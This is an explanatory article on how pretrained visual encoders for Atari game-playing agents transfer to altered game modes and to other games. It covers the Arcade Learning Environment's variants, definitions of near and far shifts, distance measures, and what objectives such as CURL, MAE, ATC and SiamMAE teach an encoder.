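# How pretrained visual encoders transfer across game variants and to different games

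## Background: visual encoders, Atari games and pretraining

A visual encoder is the part of a game-playing program that turns screen images into features, numbers that summarise what is on the screen. The rest of the program uses these features to choose a move. Because training an encoder takes a lot of play, researchers often pretrain one, meaning they train it in advance on a collection of games, and then reuse it on an altered version of one of those games or on a game outside the collection. How much the pretraining helps depends on the kind of change.

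In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) pretrained encoders on recorded play from 50 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. One of these was Space Invaders, where the player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at a grid of approaching aliens, which drop bombs. The researchers then reused the encoders on new versions of these games and on different games, including Space Invaders with invisible aliens, the shooting game Assault, and Surround, where the player avoids trails.

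In the invisible version the aliens show up only for a moment, when the player hits one of them, as Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, explain. The cannon, the shields and the bombs look as they did before, so the features that pick them out should carry over. Features for the aliens have little to respond to, and no encoder can repair that on its own, because most of the time the information is missing from the screen. (Kim and colleagues list the setting only as mode 9. If they count modes from 0, as the emulator does, the shields also move.)

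Kim and colleagues class Assault as a near shift (a new game of a known kind) and Surround as a far shift (a game with mechanics that the 50 games lack). Assault has new shapes but a familiar layout. The Farama Foundation's current documentation page for *Assault* describes a vehicle that moves sideways while a mother ship circles overhead and releases drones, so a feature that tracks small objects travelling up or down the screen might work about as well here as in Space Invaders. A pretrained encoder has much less to reuse in Surround, where there is nothing to shoot. Both players leave a trail of walls behind them, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Surround* page, a player who runs into a wall loses a point and the opponent gains one. The features that could still carry over are generic, such as where the edges are and what moved since the last frame.

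### How an agent learns to play

Atari agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, collects rewards and adjusts itself so as to collect more. At every step the agent receives an observation (the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move), which leads to a new screen and a reward, normally the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability, given what is on the screen. Many methods also estimate a value for each action: the reward that the agent can expect from now on if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers use Atari games, write the value of action *a* in state *s* under policy π as

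$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}R_{t+i}\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right]$$

where *R* is the reward at each later step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

Values transfer poorly when a game changes. Rusu and colleagues note that a difference in rules or rewards confined to a few situations can shift values everywhere, because each value sums the rewards that follow. For example, one Space Invaders setting makes bombs fall faster. The screen looks almost the same and the old features still describe it, but waiting under an alien is now riskier. An encoder may therefore remain useful after a change that makes the value estimates built on it inaccurate. Machado and colleagues criticized earlier attempts at transfer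 between Atari games for carrying over the representation and the policy together, and suggested studying each independently.

### From the screen to a joystick move

The emulator produces a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Kim and colleagues follow the standard practice of shrinking it to 84 by 84 pixels, removing the colour and stacking four consecutive frames. The stack shows which way a bomb is moving, which a single frame cannot. The agent's input is then 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values.

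These go into the encoder, which Kim and colleagues call the backbone. It is a lightly modified ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from image recognition. A convolutional network passes small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that responds to a certain shape responds to it anywhere in the picture. The output is 2,048 feature maps, each a 6-by-6 grid. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of roughly 14 by 14 pixels on the shrunken screen, and the 2,048 numbers at that position, one from each map, describe what is in and around the patch.

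The neck compresses the maps. It first multiplies each map by a grid of weights, learned separately for each game, so that the regions that matter in that game can count for more. It then pools each map's 36 cells into one and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers through two small layers, which reduce them to 512. The head, a single layer, maps the 512 numbers to 18 outputs, one for each Atari joystick action: nothing, fire, eight directions, and those eight directions with fire. Only six of these actions have distinct effects in Space Invaders, as the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page shows. The outputs are probabilities or values, depending on the training method, and the agent uses them to choose its move.

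During pretraining, the 50 games share one encoder, but each has its own head. Pretraining includes no data from Assault or Surround, so they have no heads, and playing either game with this encoder requires training a new head.

### Pretraining, and the ways to adapt

Without pretraining, an agent has to learn to interpret the screen and to play at the same time. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a 2015 agent with just three convolutional layers, learns both this way, but slowly. Machado and colleagues compared it with a method that uses hand-designed features. After 10 million frames, DQN did better in fewer than a fifth of 60 games, and the two were comparable only at 100 million. Machado and colleagues attribute DQN's need for so much data partly to having to learn a representation. Pretraining aims to learn that representation once and reuse it across many games.

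Kim and colleagues took their data from logs of DQN agents in training. They used two training runs from each of the 50 games, the first ten checkpoints from each run, and 10,000 transitions from each checkpoint. A transition is one step of play, with its screen, action and reward. The resulting 10 million transitions include both clumsy and competent play. The encoder trains on them by minimising a loss, the pretraining objective, which may, for example, measure how well the network fills in hidden parts of a frame or predicts the player's next action.

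When a pretrained encoder moves to a new game, its weights can be frozen or trained further. Kim and colleagues freeze them, then reset the neck and head and train only those. As a control, they do the same with a frozen encoder whose weights are random. If the pretrained encoder scores better than the random one, the pretrained features explain the difference, since the neck and head start afresh in both cases. The drawback is that a frozen encoder cannot learn new features. If its existing features describe trails of walls badly, the new neck and head still have to rely on them. Full fine-tuning removes this limit by training every weight on the new game, but a good final score may then come more from the new training than from the pretraining. Kim and colleagues believe that unfreezing would further help their video-trained encoders, but they report no experiment that tests this.

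Studies also differ in whether the agent practises in the new game before it is scored. Zero-shot transfer is the score before any such practice. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, measured it by training agents for 50 million frames on the default version of a game and then running them on other versions. This requires a complete agent, including the head. A freshly reset head chooses moves more or less arbitrarily, so the design of Kim and colleagues has no meaningful zero-shot score. Their results all concern adaptation, which is performance after some training on data from the new game. A phrase like "the encoder generalises to Surround" can obscure this distinction, because the encoder stayed fixed but the layers above it were trained on 50,000 steps of Surround.

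Those 50,000 steps can come from the agent's own play or, as in behaviour cloning, from another player's. Each cloning example pairs a screen *o* with the action *a* that an expert took. Training minimises −log π(*a*|*o*) averaged over the examples, which raises the probability of the expert's choice, and does not use rewards. Kim and colleagues train for 100 passes over the 50,000 frames and then score the agent over 100 episodes. For Assault, the expert is a DQN agent from the end of its training. The DQN logs do not cover Surround, so Kim and colleagues first trained an expert for 2 million steps using Rainbow, an algorithm that adds several later improvements to DQN. Cloning therefore needs an existing competent player of the new game. Another known weakness is that the clone has no example to follow when it reaches a screen the expert never reached.

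In online reinforcement learning, the agent plays the new game itself and learns from the rewards. Kim and colleagues again use Rainbow and allow 50,000 steps. The agent moves at random at first, and the share of random moves drops to 2% during training. 50,000 steps is very few compared with Rusu and colleagues, who gave their agents 200 million steps to learn a version of a game from scratch and 10 million to adapt an agent trained on the default version. After 50,000 steps, an agent may have barely discovered where the points come from, so a low score may reflect poor exploration as much as poor features.

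### The Arcade Learning Environment and its switches

All these experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that connects a learning program to an Atari emulator. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a test of general competence across many games and listed transfer learning and imitation learning among the problems it poses. Every game can use the same screen format and 18 actions, so a researcher can move an encoder from one game to another without rebuilding the rest of the agent.

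Machado and colleagues revised the ALE in two ways that matter for transfer. The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, and in the original ALE each game started in the same state and the same moves always produced the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen, and its score would then be useless for judging an encoder. One of the revisions was to add "sticky actions", where the emulator ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous move with a probability of 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page, this value was chosen because it was the highest at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls.

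The other change let programs use the console's mode and difficulty switches. Many Atari cartridges held several versions of a game, which players selected with these switches, but the ALE had previously offered only the default. Machado and colleagues call each combination of mode and difficulty a "flavor" and list the number of single-player settings for each game. The description of Hero below follows Farebrother and colleagues, and the other descriptions follow Rusu and colleagues.

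| Game | Modes × difficulties | What the switches change |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 16 × 2 = 32 | Moving shields, zigzagging or faster bombs, invisible aliens, a wider cannon |
| Breakout | 12 × 2 = 24 | Scoring rules, control over the ball, an invisible wall, a narrower paddle |
| Freeway | 8 × 2 = 16 | Density and speed of traffic, how far a collision throws the player back |
| Hero | 5 × 1 = 5 | The level at which the player starts |
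| Assault | 1 × 1 = 1 | Nothing |

Machado and colleagues thought negative transfer, where earlier training does harm, would be less likely between such closely related versions than between different games. Rusu and colleagues add that the designers meant the versions as a curriculum for human players, so what a player learns in the default game ought to help in the rest.

Atari games are attractive for controlled tests mainly because other people made them for other purposes. Researchers who build their own test variants can unintentionally build ones that suit their method. Atari largely removes that risk, though the experimenter still picks the games. Farebrother and colleagues used a few versions of four games, whereas Rusu and colleagues used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Researchers also decide which games count as near or far. The switches provide far more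 versions of some games than others, so an experiment on versions of the same game can use 32 versions of Space Invaders but has no alternative versions of Assault to use. Surround was only added to the ALE in version 0.7. The release note, *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, lists it among the additions with the other four games that Kim and colleagues use for far shifts (Klax, Othello, Basic Math and Human Cannonball).

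Pretraining followed by fine-tuning has a reputation for generalising well in image recognition and language processing, and game-playing research has been adopting this approach. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark because they doubted the evidence that it generalises well in games. Most evaluations, they argue, test an encoder in environments close to its pretraining data, where an encoder with features tailored to 50 particular games and one with features that suit games in general could both do well. Some researchers had tested larger shifts, but their pretrained models differed in data and architecture as well as pretraining objective, so it was hard to tell which difference was responsible for a result. Kim and colleagues hold the data source and the main architecture fixed, so that mainly the objective varies.

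## How a game can change, and what counts as a near or far shift

An Atari game can change in how it looks, how it behaves and what it rewards. These changes reach a pretrained encoder by different routes, so it helps to write the game as a decision process with a separate term for each part:

$$G=(S,\,A,\,T,\,R,\,q,\,\gamma)$$

*S* is the set of states. A state is everything the console tracks, such as the ball's position and direction and which bricks remain. *A* is the set of actions. The transition dynamics *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) give the probability of each possible next state, *R* gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The observation function *q*(*o*|*s*) determines the screen *o* shown in state *s*. Rusu and colleagues leave out *q* and treat the screen as the state, whereas Kim and colleagues include it. The distinction matters for an encoder because it receives only the screen.

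### Changes to the screen, the dynamics and the reward

Versions of Breakout illustrate each kind of change. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of coloured bricks, scoring points for each brick knocked out. One version hides the wall and lights it up briefly when the ball removes a brick. The ball still bounces off the hidden bricks and they are worth the same points, so only *q* has changed.

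In "Breakthru", the ball keeps going through the bricks instead of bouncing off. The wall looks the same, but the dynamics *T* are different. A change like this still affects the encoder's input, because different screens come up during play and objects can move differently across the four stacked frames.

"Timed Breakout" changes the goal. In the default game, the player has to clear two walls and lose as few of the five balls as possible. In the timed version, the player has to clear one wall quickly, and lost balls do not matter. The screen also changes slightly, because the counter shows seconds instead of points. Rusu and colleagues describe the dynamics as identical to those of regular Breakout. By their own account of the rules, that can only hold until the first wall is gone, since the default game then has a second.

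If only the reward changed, a frozen encoder would produce the same features for each screen as before, so the neck and head would have to do all the adapting. The features could still be unsuitable, for example if the new reward depends on the time and the encoder has learned to ignore the time counter.

Many switches change several parts of a game at once. The difficulty switch in Space Invaders widens the player's cannon, which changes both the picture and the dynamics, because a bomb that would have missed the old cannon now hits. In Breakout, the same switch makes the paddle a quarter narrower, which also changes both. Research on transfer often assumes simpler differences, for example that two tasks differ only in their observations or only in their rewards. Rusu and colleagues argue that the Atari versions do not fit such assumptions. Even for the wider cannon, they see no obvious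 way to apply methods designed for purely visual changes.

Some changes never reach the encoder at all. Kim and colleagues convert every frame to greyscale first. A common formula for the brightness *Y* of a pixel with red, green and blue values *r*, *g* and *b* is

$$Y=0.299\,r+0.587\,g+0.114\,b$$

In greyscale, a red of (200, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 102, 0) both become 60, so repainting an object from one to the other leaves the encoder's input unchanged. Repainting it in a blue of (0, 0, 200) gives 23, which does change the input. The conversion can also remove information the player needs. Klax, one of the games that Kim and colleagues use for far shifts, is about matching colours. If two of its colours have nearly the same brightness, the encoder cannot tell them apart, however good its pretraining was.

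Shrinking the frame has a similar effect on small shapes. Each pixel of the 84-by-84 image covers about 2.5 rows and 1.9 columns of the original, and some Atari objects are only one or two pixels in size.

The encoder's input can also shift when the game stays the same. Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained several visual models for Breakout on a million frames of random play. Random players do not get far, so the data lacked screens with few bricks left. An agent built on the frozen models averaged about 100 points. After the researchers collected new data that included expert play and retrained both the models and the agent, the average rose to about 346. Only the mix of states in the pretraining data had changed, and that mix depends on the player as well as the game.

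### The 72 variants and their factors

Rusu and colleagues used the switches for an experiment with 72 versions, organised into a factorial design that includes every combination of each game's named factors. This gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of Space Invaders, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 of Breakout, and 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 of Freeway, where the player tries to get a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as often as possible. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their descriptions in the terms introduced above, and a few entries could arguably be classified differently.

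| Game | Factor | Settings | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Difficulty | Normal or wider cannon | Screen and dynamics |
| Space Invaders | Shields | Fixed or moving | Dynamics |
| Space Invaders | Bomb path | Normal or zigzag | Dynamics |
| Space Invaders | Bomb speed | Normal or fast | Dynamics |
| Space Invaders | Aliens | Visible or invisible | Screen |
| Breakout | Difficulty | Normal or narrower paddle | Screen and dynamics |
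| Breakout | Rules | Standard, timed or Breakthru | Timed: reward and screen. Breakthru: dynamics |
| Breakout | Extras | None, steerable ball, catchable ball or invisible wall | Ball: dynamics. Wall: screen |
| Freeway | Difficulty | A collision costs one lane or the whole crossing | Dynamics |
| Freeway | Traffic | Four densities | Dynamics |
| Freeway | Vehicle speeds | Constant or random | Dynamics |

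The emulator's mode number encodes which factors have changed. In Space Invaders, moving shields add 1 to the number, zigzagging bombs add 2, fast bombs add 4 and invisible aliens add 8.

This design lets a researcher compare two versions that differ in a single factor and check for interactions, where two changes together do more or less harm than their separate effects would suggest. Rusu and colleagues found significant interactions in all three games, so the number of altered switches is a poor measure of how far a version is from the default. Some factors also affect scores more than others. In Space Invaders, the wider cannon accounted for more of the variation in zero-shot scores than the invisible aliens did, although it is a much smaller visual change.

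The design treats "extras" as one factor with four settings, so no version of Breakout has both a steerable ball and an invisible wall. It also has no factor that changes only the reward, so the 72 versions can't be used to test an encoder on a new reward in an otherwise unchanged game.

### Which games count as near and far

Kim and colleagues work mainly with whole games. Their Atari Pre-training Benchmark has three groups of games. The in-distribution group is the 50 games used for pretraining, whose main genres are mazes, tracking, vertical shooting and horizontal shooting. The near group has ten games from the same genres that were not used in pretraining: Alien, Assault, Asterix, Beam Rider, Journey Escape, Pong, Pooyan, River Raid, Seaquest and Venture. The far group is Basic Math, Human Cannonball, Klax, Othello and Surround.

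Parts of this grouping are debatable judgements. Human Cannonball counts as far because it involves projectiles moving against gravity, although the 50 pretraining games include Double Dunk, a basketball game, and Video Pinball, where the ball keeps falling towards the flippers. A new game also changes several things at once. Assault differs from Space Invaders in its graphics, dynamics and scoring, so we can't tell which of these caused a poor result there.

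Other researchers define the shift differently. Rusu and colleagues use a new mode or difficulty setting of a known game, as do Farebrother, Machado and Bowling. Piccoli and colleagues also use edited games from a collection called HackAtari. In one version of Pong, the computer's paddle moves only after the player has hit the ball, which changes the dynamics. In Breakout they recolour the paddle and the bricks. One of the colours is black, which makes the bricks in effect invisible against the black background, so the change is more than cosmetic. Studies of agents trained on many games often hold out a few games without grading how far they are from the training games. "Out of distribution" can therefore mean anything from an ordinary Breakout wall with most of its bricks gone to a game of Othello.

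Kim and colleagues decided against using modes for their near group because they think a new mode makes only slight changes, such as the colour or shape of some objects. They compare it to training a house-cleaning robot on differently coloured or shaped objects within the same house, and they think it unrealistic to assume that the robot will work in the house where it trained. To support the choice, they tested one altered mode in each of 21 games and found that the pretraining objectives compared with each other much as they had on the original games.

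Kim and colleagues have a point about the robot, since a manufacturer cannot collect pretraining data in every customer's home, and testing within one game is weak evidence about a new home. But they understate how much the modes change a game. Greyscale conversion removes pure colour changes, and the modes of Space Invaders and Breakout include faster bombs and a ball that passes through walls. Their introduction gives object speed as an example of what differs in a near game, and faster bombs fit that description. The test on 21 games does not settle the matter either. It shows that the objectives ranked in roughly the same order, which could happen even if every one of them lost half its score.

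Changes within the same house are also realistic, since a cleaning robot may have to cope with a new carpet or a worn wheel long after its first day there. Mode changes probably belong in a separate group, closer than the near games.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "near" and "far" come from out-of-distribution detection in image classification, the task of detecting images that don't belong to any class the classifier was trained on. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) distinguished near cases, where these images meaningfully resemble the training images, from far cases, where the two are unrelated. They expected near cases to be more common in practice. In a medical system, for example, patients with unusual combinations of diseases will be more common than completely broken sensors.

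Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Winkens and colleagues with the distinction and illustrate it with a classifier that knows the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of things like fish, flowers and household devices. Photographs of house numbers are far from these. Photographs from CIFAR-10, a sister collection with ten other classes such as cats and trucks, are near. At the time, the best detectors scored about 99% on the house numbers but only about 85% on CIFAR-10. (The score is the probability that the detector finds a random unfamiliar image more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.)

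Near shifts are harder to detect than far ones because an unfamiliar image that resembles the familiar ones is easy to miss. In transfer, the resemblance is supposed to help. An encoder that produces much the same features for an alien in Space Invaders and a drone in Assault is useful for playing Assault, but the similar features make it harder to notice that the game has changed.

Image researchers do not agree on a definition either. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, near datasets contain new classes, and far datasets also have an obviously different style of image. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses "near" where both the classes and the styles are similar and "far" where both differ. It adds "adjacent" for cases with even more overlap, such as the same face with a different expression. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) again emphasizes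 classes, so wolves are near for a classifier trained to recognize dogs.

None of these definitions carries over directly to games. A screen from Surround has no class label, and Kim and colleagues count the game as far because of what the player has to do, which a still image may not show. *OpenOOD*'s definition requires new classes, so recoloured Breakout would not count as out of distribution. "Adjacent" describes a mode change fairly well, though, since nearly everything on the screen stays the same and the small part that changes can be the important part.

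### Can the distance be measured?

A measured distance might settle disagreements about which games are near. Winkens and colleagues argued for measuring distance with images, pointing out that the choice of unfamiliar dataset is subjective. Their measure, the Confusion Log Probability, is based on how likely a classifier is to confuse unfamiliar images with the familiar classes. By this measure, leopards are close to CIFAR-10, which contains cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees are far from it.

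*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) groups image datasets automatically instead of by hand. It computes four distances between datasets using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and a clustering algorithm then divides the datasets into near, mid and far. The resulting order depends on the starting dataset, and the four distances can disagree. For example, from one starting dataset, a dataset of textures is farther than a dataset of places by one measure (0.67 against 0.64) but closer by another (1.06 against 1.15).

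Researchers could do the same with games by running frames from two games through a fixed image model and comparing the features. One standard choice, the Fréchet distance, uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set of features:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

This would take little compute and would not require an agent to learn the new game. However, the formula does not account for actions, rewards or the order of the frames. It would also give a nonzero distance between a beginner's frames and an expert's frames of the same game, as in the Breakout data of Piccoli and colleagues. The distance would also depend on the image model. A general model like CLIP may not capture a bomb that is two pixels wide, and if the features came from the pretrained encoders themselves, every encoder would give a different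 distance.

A second approach compares the tasks. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) sets two requirements for a distance between decision processes. A smaller distance should mean a greater benefit from transfer, and researchers should be able to compute the distance before the transfer experiment, or at least during it. The paper separates metrics that compare the structure of two tasks from metrics that compare an agent's performance on them.

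*Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a test of structural metrics. The method computes a distance δ(*s*,*t*) between every state *s* of one task *M* and every state *t* of another task *N*, and then reduces all these distances to one number. One way to do this is the Hausdorff distance:

$$d_H(M,N)=\max\left\{\max_{s\in M}\min_{t\in N}\delta(s,t),\ \max_{t\in N}\min_{s\in M}\delta(s,t)\right\}$$

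One measure of the distance between two tasks matches each state in one task to its closest counterpart in the other, then takes the distance of the worst match. The researchers found no correlation between these single numbers and how well agents transferred. The state-by-state distances did seem to help with transfer, so the researchers suspect that reducing them to one number causes the problem. This is plausible for games too. Pong and Breakout both have a ball and a paddle, but only Breakout has bricks, and an overall distance doesn't show which of these an encoder can reuse.

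*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (2024) proposes another metric for decision processes. Such metrics are hard to apply to Atari games because the console's 128 bytes of working memory allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, far too many to compare one by one. A metric that compares only the underlying states, dynamics and rewards also misses changes to the observation function, so it could put Space Invaders with invisible aliens at a distance of zero from the default game.

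The third approach is to measure transfer directly. Rusu and colleagues trained an expert on each version of a game, then ran it on every other version with no further training. They recorded each score as a percentage of the score achieved by the expert trained on the version being tested. For Space Invaders, this gives a 32 × 32 matrix. The default game was often not the best source, especially for versions with many changes. In Freeway, experts transferred well between the two difficulty settings.

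A transfer matrix measures the combined effect of differences in the screen, the dynamics and the reward. An expert on one version may do well on another without the reverse being true, so the matrix is not a distance in the strict sense. At 200 million steps per expert, training 72 experts takes 14.4 billion steps, even before any search for good training settings. The matrix is also ready only after the transfer experiment is over, so it cannot predict the result.

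Another problem for studying encoders is that each cell scores a complete agent. When an expert fails on a new version, its features may still be adequate and only its policy out of date. Applying Kim and colleagues' frozen-encoder design to every pair of versions would isolate the encoder's contribution, but "distance" would then be defined by the transfer result and could not explain it.

### A case where looks and task disagree

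Consider two versions of Breakout, Breakthru and the one with the invisible wall. Which is closer to the default game?

Judging by appearance, Breakthru is the nearer shift. When the player serves the first ball, the screen should show the same wall, paddle and ball as the default game, so the feature distance between these opening frames would be close to zero. In the other version, the whole wall is missing. The difference between the two versions' distances from the default would narrow somewhat over a full game, because a ball that passes through bricks leaves different holes from one that bounces.

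Comparing the tasks gives the opposite answer, with Breakthru as the larger shift. When the wall is invisible, the ball bounces as before, so an agent that is good at getting its paddle under the ball can keep doing so. Rusu and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch scored nearly the same whether the wall was visible or not. In Breakthru, the ball continues through the wall instead of bouncing off the first brick it hits, and it quickly picks up speed. The agent therefore has to relearn its timing, and its old value estimates are wrong for many positions. The factor that includes Breakthru had the strongest effect on zero-shot scores in Breakout, but it also includes the timed version, so the effect is not due to Breakthru alone.

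A frozen encoder from the default game would face a different problem in each version. In Breakthru, its features for the ball, paddle and bricks should mostly still work, except perhaps when the ball moves faster than it ever did in pretraining. The new head has to learn how to use those features. With the invisible wall, the brick features have almost nothing to respond to, and four frames are too few to recover where the gaps are. This seems to do little harm in Breakout, probably because the agent mainly needs to return the ball. Making the aliens invisible in Space Invaders is the same kind of edit, but it affected how well agents learned from scratch. Invisible aliens are hard to aim at, whereas a Breakout player can score by hitting almost any part of the wall.

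## What each pretraining objective teaches the encoder

A pretraining objective trains an encoder to predict something. Training tends to preserve information that improves the prediction, because that information lowers the loss. Other information may survive by chance, but the encoder can also discard it without raising the loss, and a frozen encoder cannot relearn it later.

Kim and colleagues group their pretraining objectives by the data each one uses. Each "screen" in the table is a stack of four frames, so even the inputs to the image objectives contain some motion information.

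| Data | Objective | Input | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CURL | A slightly altered screen | Which screen in the batch is another copy of it |
| Images | Masked autoencoder (MAE) | A screen with 90% of its feature grid hidden | The pixels of the hidden parts |
| Video | Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC) | A screen | Which screen in the batch comes three steps later |
| Video | Siamese masked autoencoder (SiamMAE) | A screen, plus 5% of the feature grid of a slightly later one | The hidden parts of the later screen |
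| Video | R3M-style loss | A screen | Which screen comes three steps later, with the one six steps later as a decoy |
| Actions | Behaviour cloning | A screen | The action that the recorded player took |
| Actions | Inverse dynamics | Two consecutive screens | The action taken between them |
| Actions | Self-Predictive Representations (SPR) | A screen and the next four actions | The features of the next four screens |
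| Actions and rewards | Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | A screen, an action, the reward and the next screen | The value of each action |
| Actions and rewards | Decision Transformer | A short history of screens and actions, with the rewards still to come | The next action |

### Images

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) trains an encoder to match two altered copies of the same screen while an agent learns to play, whereas Kim and colleagues do this beforehand. Each copy gets a random shift of up to four pixels and a small change in brightness. The encoder turns one copy, the anchor, into a vector *q*. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, turns the other copy into the positive, *k*₊. Copies of the other screens in the batch supply the negatives, *k*₁ to *k*ₖ₋₁ for a batch of *K* screens.

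The loss, called InfoNCE, is low when the anchor matches its positive better than it matches the negatives. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(q^{\top}Wk_+)}{\exp(q^{\top}Wk_+)+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\exp(q^{\top}Wk_i)}$$

where *W* is a learned matrix. Kim and colleagues leave out *W*, so their similarity score is simply the dot product of the two vectors. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct match.

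Suppose a batch has three screens, A and B from Breakout and C from Space Invaders. A′, B′ and C′ are their second copies, and the similarity scores in the middle columns are made up.

| Anchor | A′ | B′ | C′ | Probability of the correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

For A, the probability is *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*² + *e*⁰) = 20.1/28.5 = 0.71, and −log 0.71 is about 0.35. The average loss is 0.18. An encoder that scored every pair equally would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

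A's loss comes mostly from its similarity to B′. Lowering that similarity score by 2 would cut the loss to 0.09, while lowering A's score with C′ by 2 would only cut it to 0.32. Negatives that resemble the anchor therefore teach the encoder more, and these may be scarce in multi-game pretraining. Kim and colleagues use batches of 512 screens. If the 50 games are evenly mixed, only about ten screens in a batch come from the same game as the anchor, and the encoder can rule out the others by recognising the game.

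To succeed at CURL, an encoder has to keep enough of the layout to tell screens apart, but it can discard small shifts of the whole picture, overall brightness and anything redundant. In Breakout, the pattern of missing bricks may be enough to identify a screen, and representing the ball would then do little to reduce the loss.

A masked autoencoder is trained to fill in missing parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided photographs into patches, hid 75% of them at random and gave the encoder only the rest. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicted the hidden pixels, and the loss was the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The researchers hid so much because a single missing patch is easy to guess from its neighbours. A simple classifier on the frozen features reached 73.5% accuracy with 75% masking, compared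 with 54.6% at the worst masking ratio. When they fine-tuned all the weights, ratios from 40% to 80% worked well, so the choice of ratio mattered less when the encoder could keep learning.

Kim and colleagues had to adapt this method because their encoder is convolutional. They run the whole screen through the encoder and then hide 90% of the 36 cells in its 6-by-6 output, which leaves about four. Each remaining cell can contain information about its surroundings because the convolutions come before the masking. The task therefore differs somewhat from the original, where the encoder never receives the hidden patches.

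The encoder has to keep whatever helps to redraw the screen, including scenery that has no effect on play. It can discard small objects with little increase in error. Each cell stands for a patch of 14 by 14 pixels in four frames, or 784 brightness values. A two-pixel ball takes up 8 of them, about 1%. If the ball differs from the background by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out adds 8 × 0.36/784 = 0.004 to the patch's mean squared error. Leaving out an object with the same contrast that fills half the patch adds 0.18.

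### Video

ATC differs from CURL only in its positive, which comes from *o*ₜ₊₃, the screen three steps after the anchor's screen *o*ₜ. The formula is the same, and the arithmetic in the example still holds if A′ is the screen three steps after A. Kim and colleagues used the same encoder, image alterations and similarity score for both methods, but trained CURL for 20 passes over the data and ATC for 100.

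Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced ATC in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* to learn features without rewards. They argue that features are hard to learn from rewards when rewards are rare, and that features learned this way may be useful for only one task.

Matching a screen to a later one should push the encoder to represent where things are heading, but the encoder can also find the match from details that change slowly. Stooke and colleagues examined this in Breakout by mapping where several encoders responded most strongly on an example screen. A version of ATC that led to poor play relied heavily on the paddle. When they added random shifts and filled each batch with runs of neighbouring steps, which made the negatives harder, the encoder responded most strongly near the ball and the agent played better. Using neighbouring steps made no difference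 in the other Atari games they tested.

Most of the ATC encoders picked the correct match from hundreds of candidates well over 90% of the time. This accuracy did not correlate strongly with how well agents later played, so a low pretraining loss is weak evidence that the features are useful.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, found another weakness of objectives that relate screens over time without using actions. They used a simple game in which the player moves a gripper to catch falling fruit and has to open it in time. Encoders pretrained with such objectives and then frozen had almost no information about whether the gripper was open, and agents built on them did little better than if they had opened and closed it at random. A single action opens or closes the gripper, so its current state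 does not help predict its later state. This failure may be rarer in Atari games, where most objects move more gradually.

SiamMAE applies masking to pairs of screens from different times. Kim and colleagues encode the earlier screen in full, then hide 95% of a screen from one to three steps later and encode the rest. The decoder uses the earlier screen to fill in the later one. It can copy most of the background, so the difficult part is probably filling in whatever has moved. The encoder has to keep information about what objects look like and how they move, but the loss is still an error on pixels, so small objects contribute little to it.

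Kim and colleagues sorted their 50 pretraining games and ten near games by object size (20 small, 30 medium and ten large) to check whether masking suits some games better than others. They compared two masking methods, MAE and SiamMAE, with CURL and ATC. The masking methods did worse in games with small objects, such as Pong and Breakout, and better in games with large ones, such as Boxing. The researchers had predicted this because a mask can cover a tiny object completely. However, a tiny object also contributes little to the pixel error, which would produce the same pattern, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. The groups also contain different games, so something other than object size could contribute.

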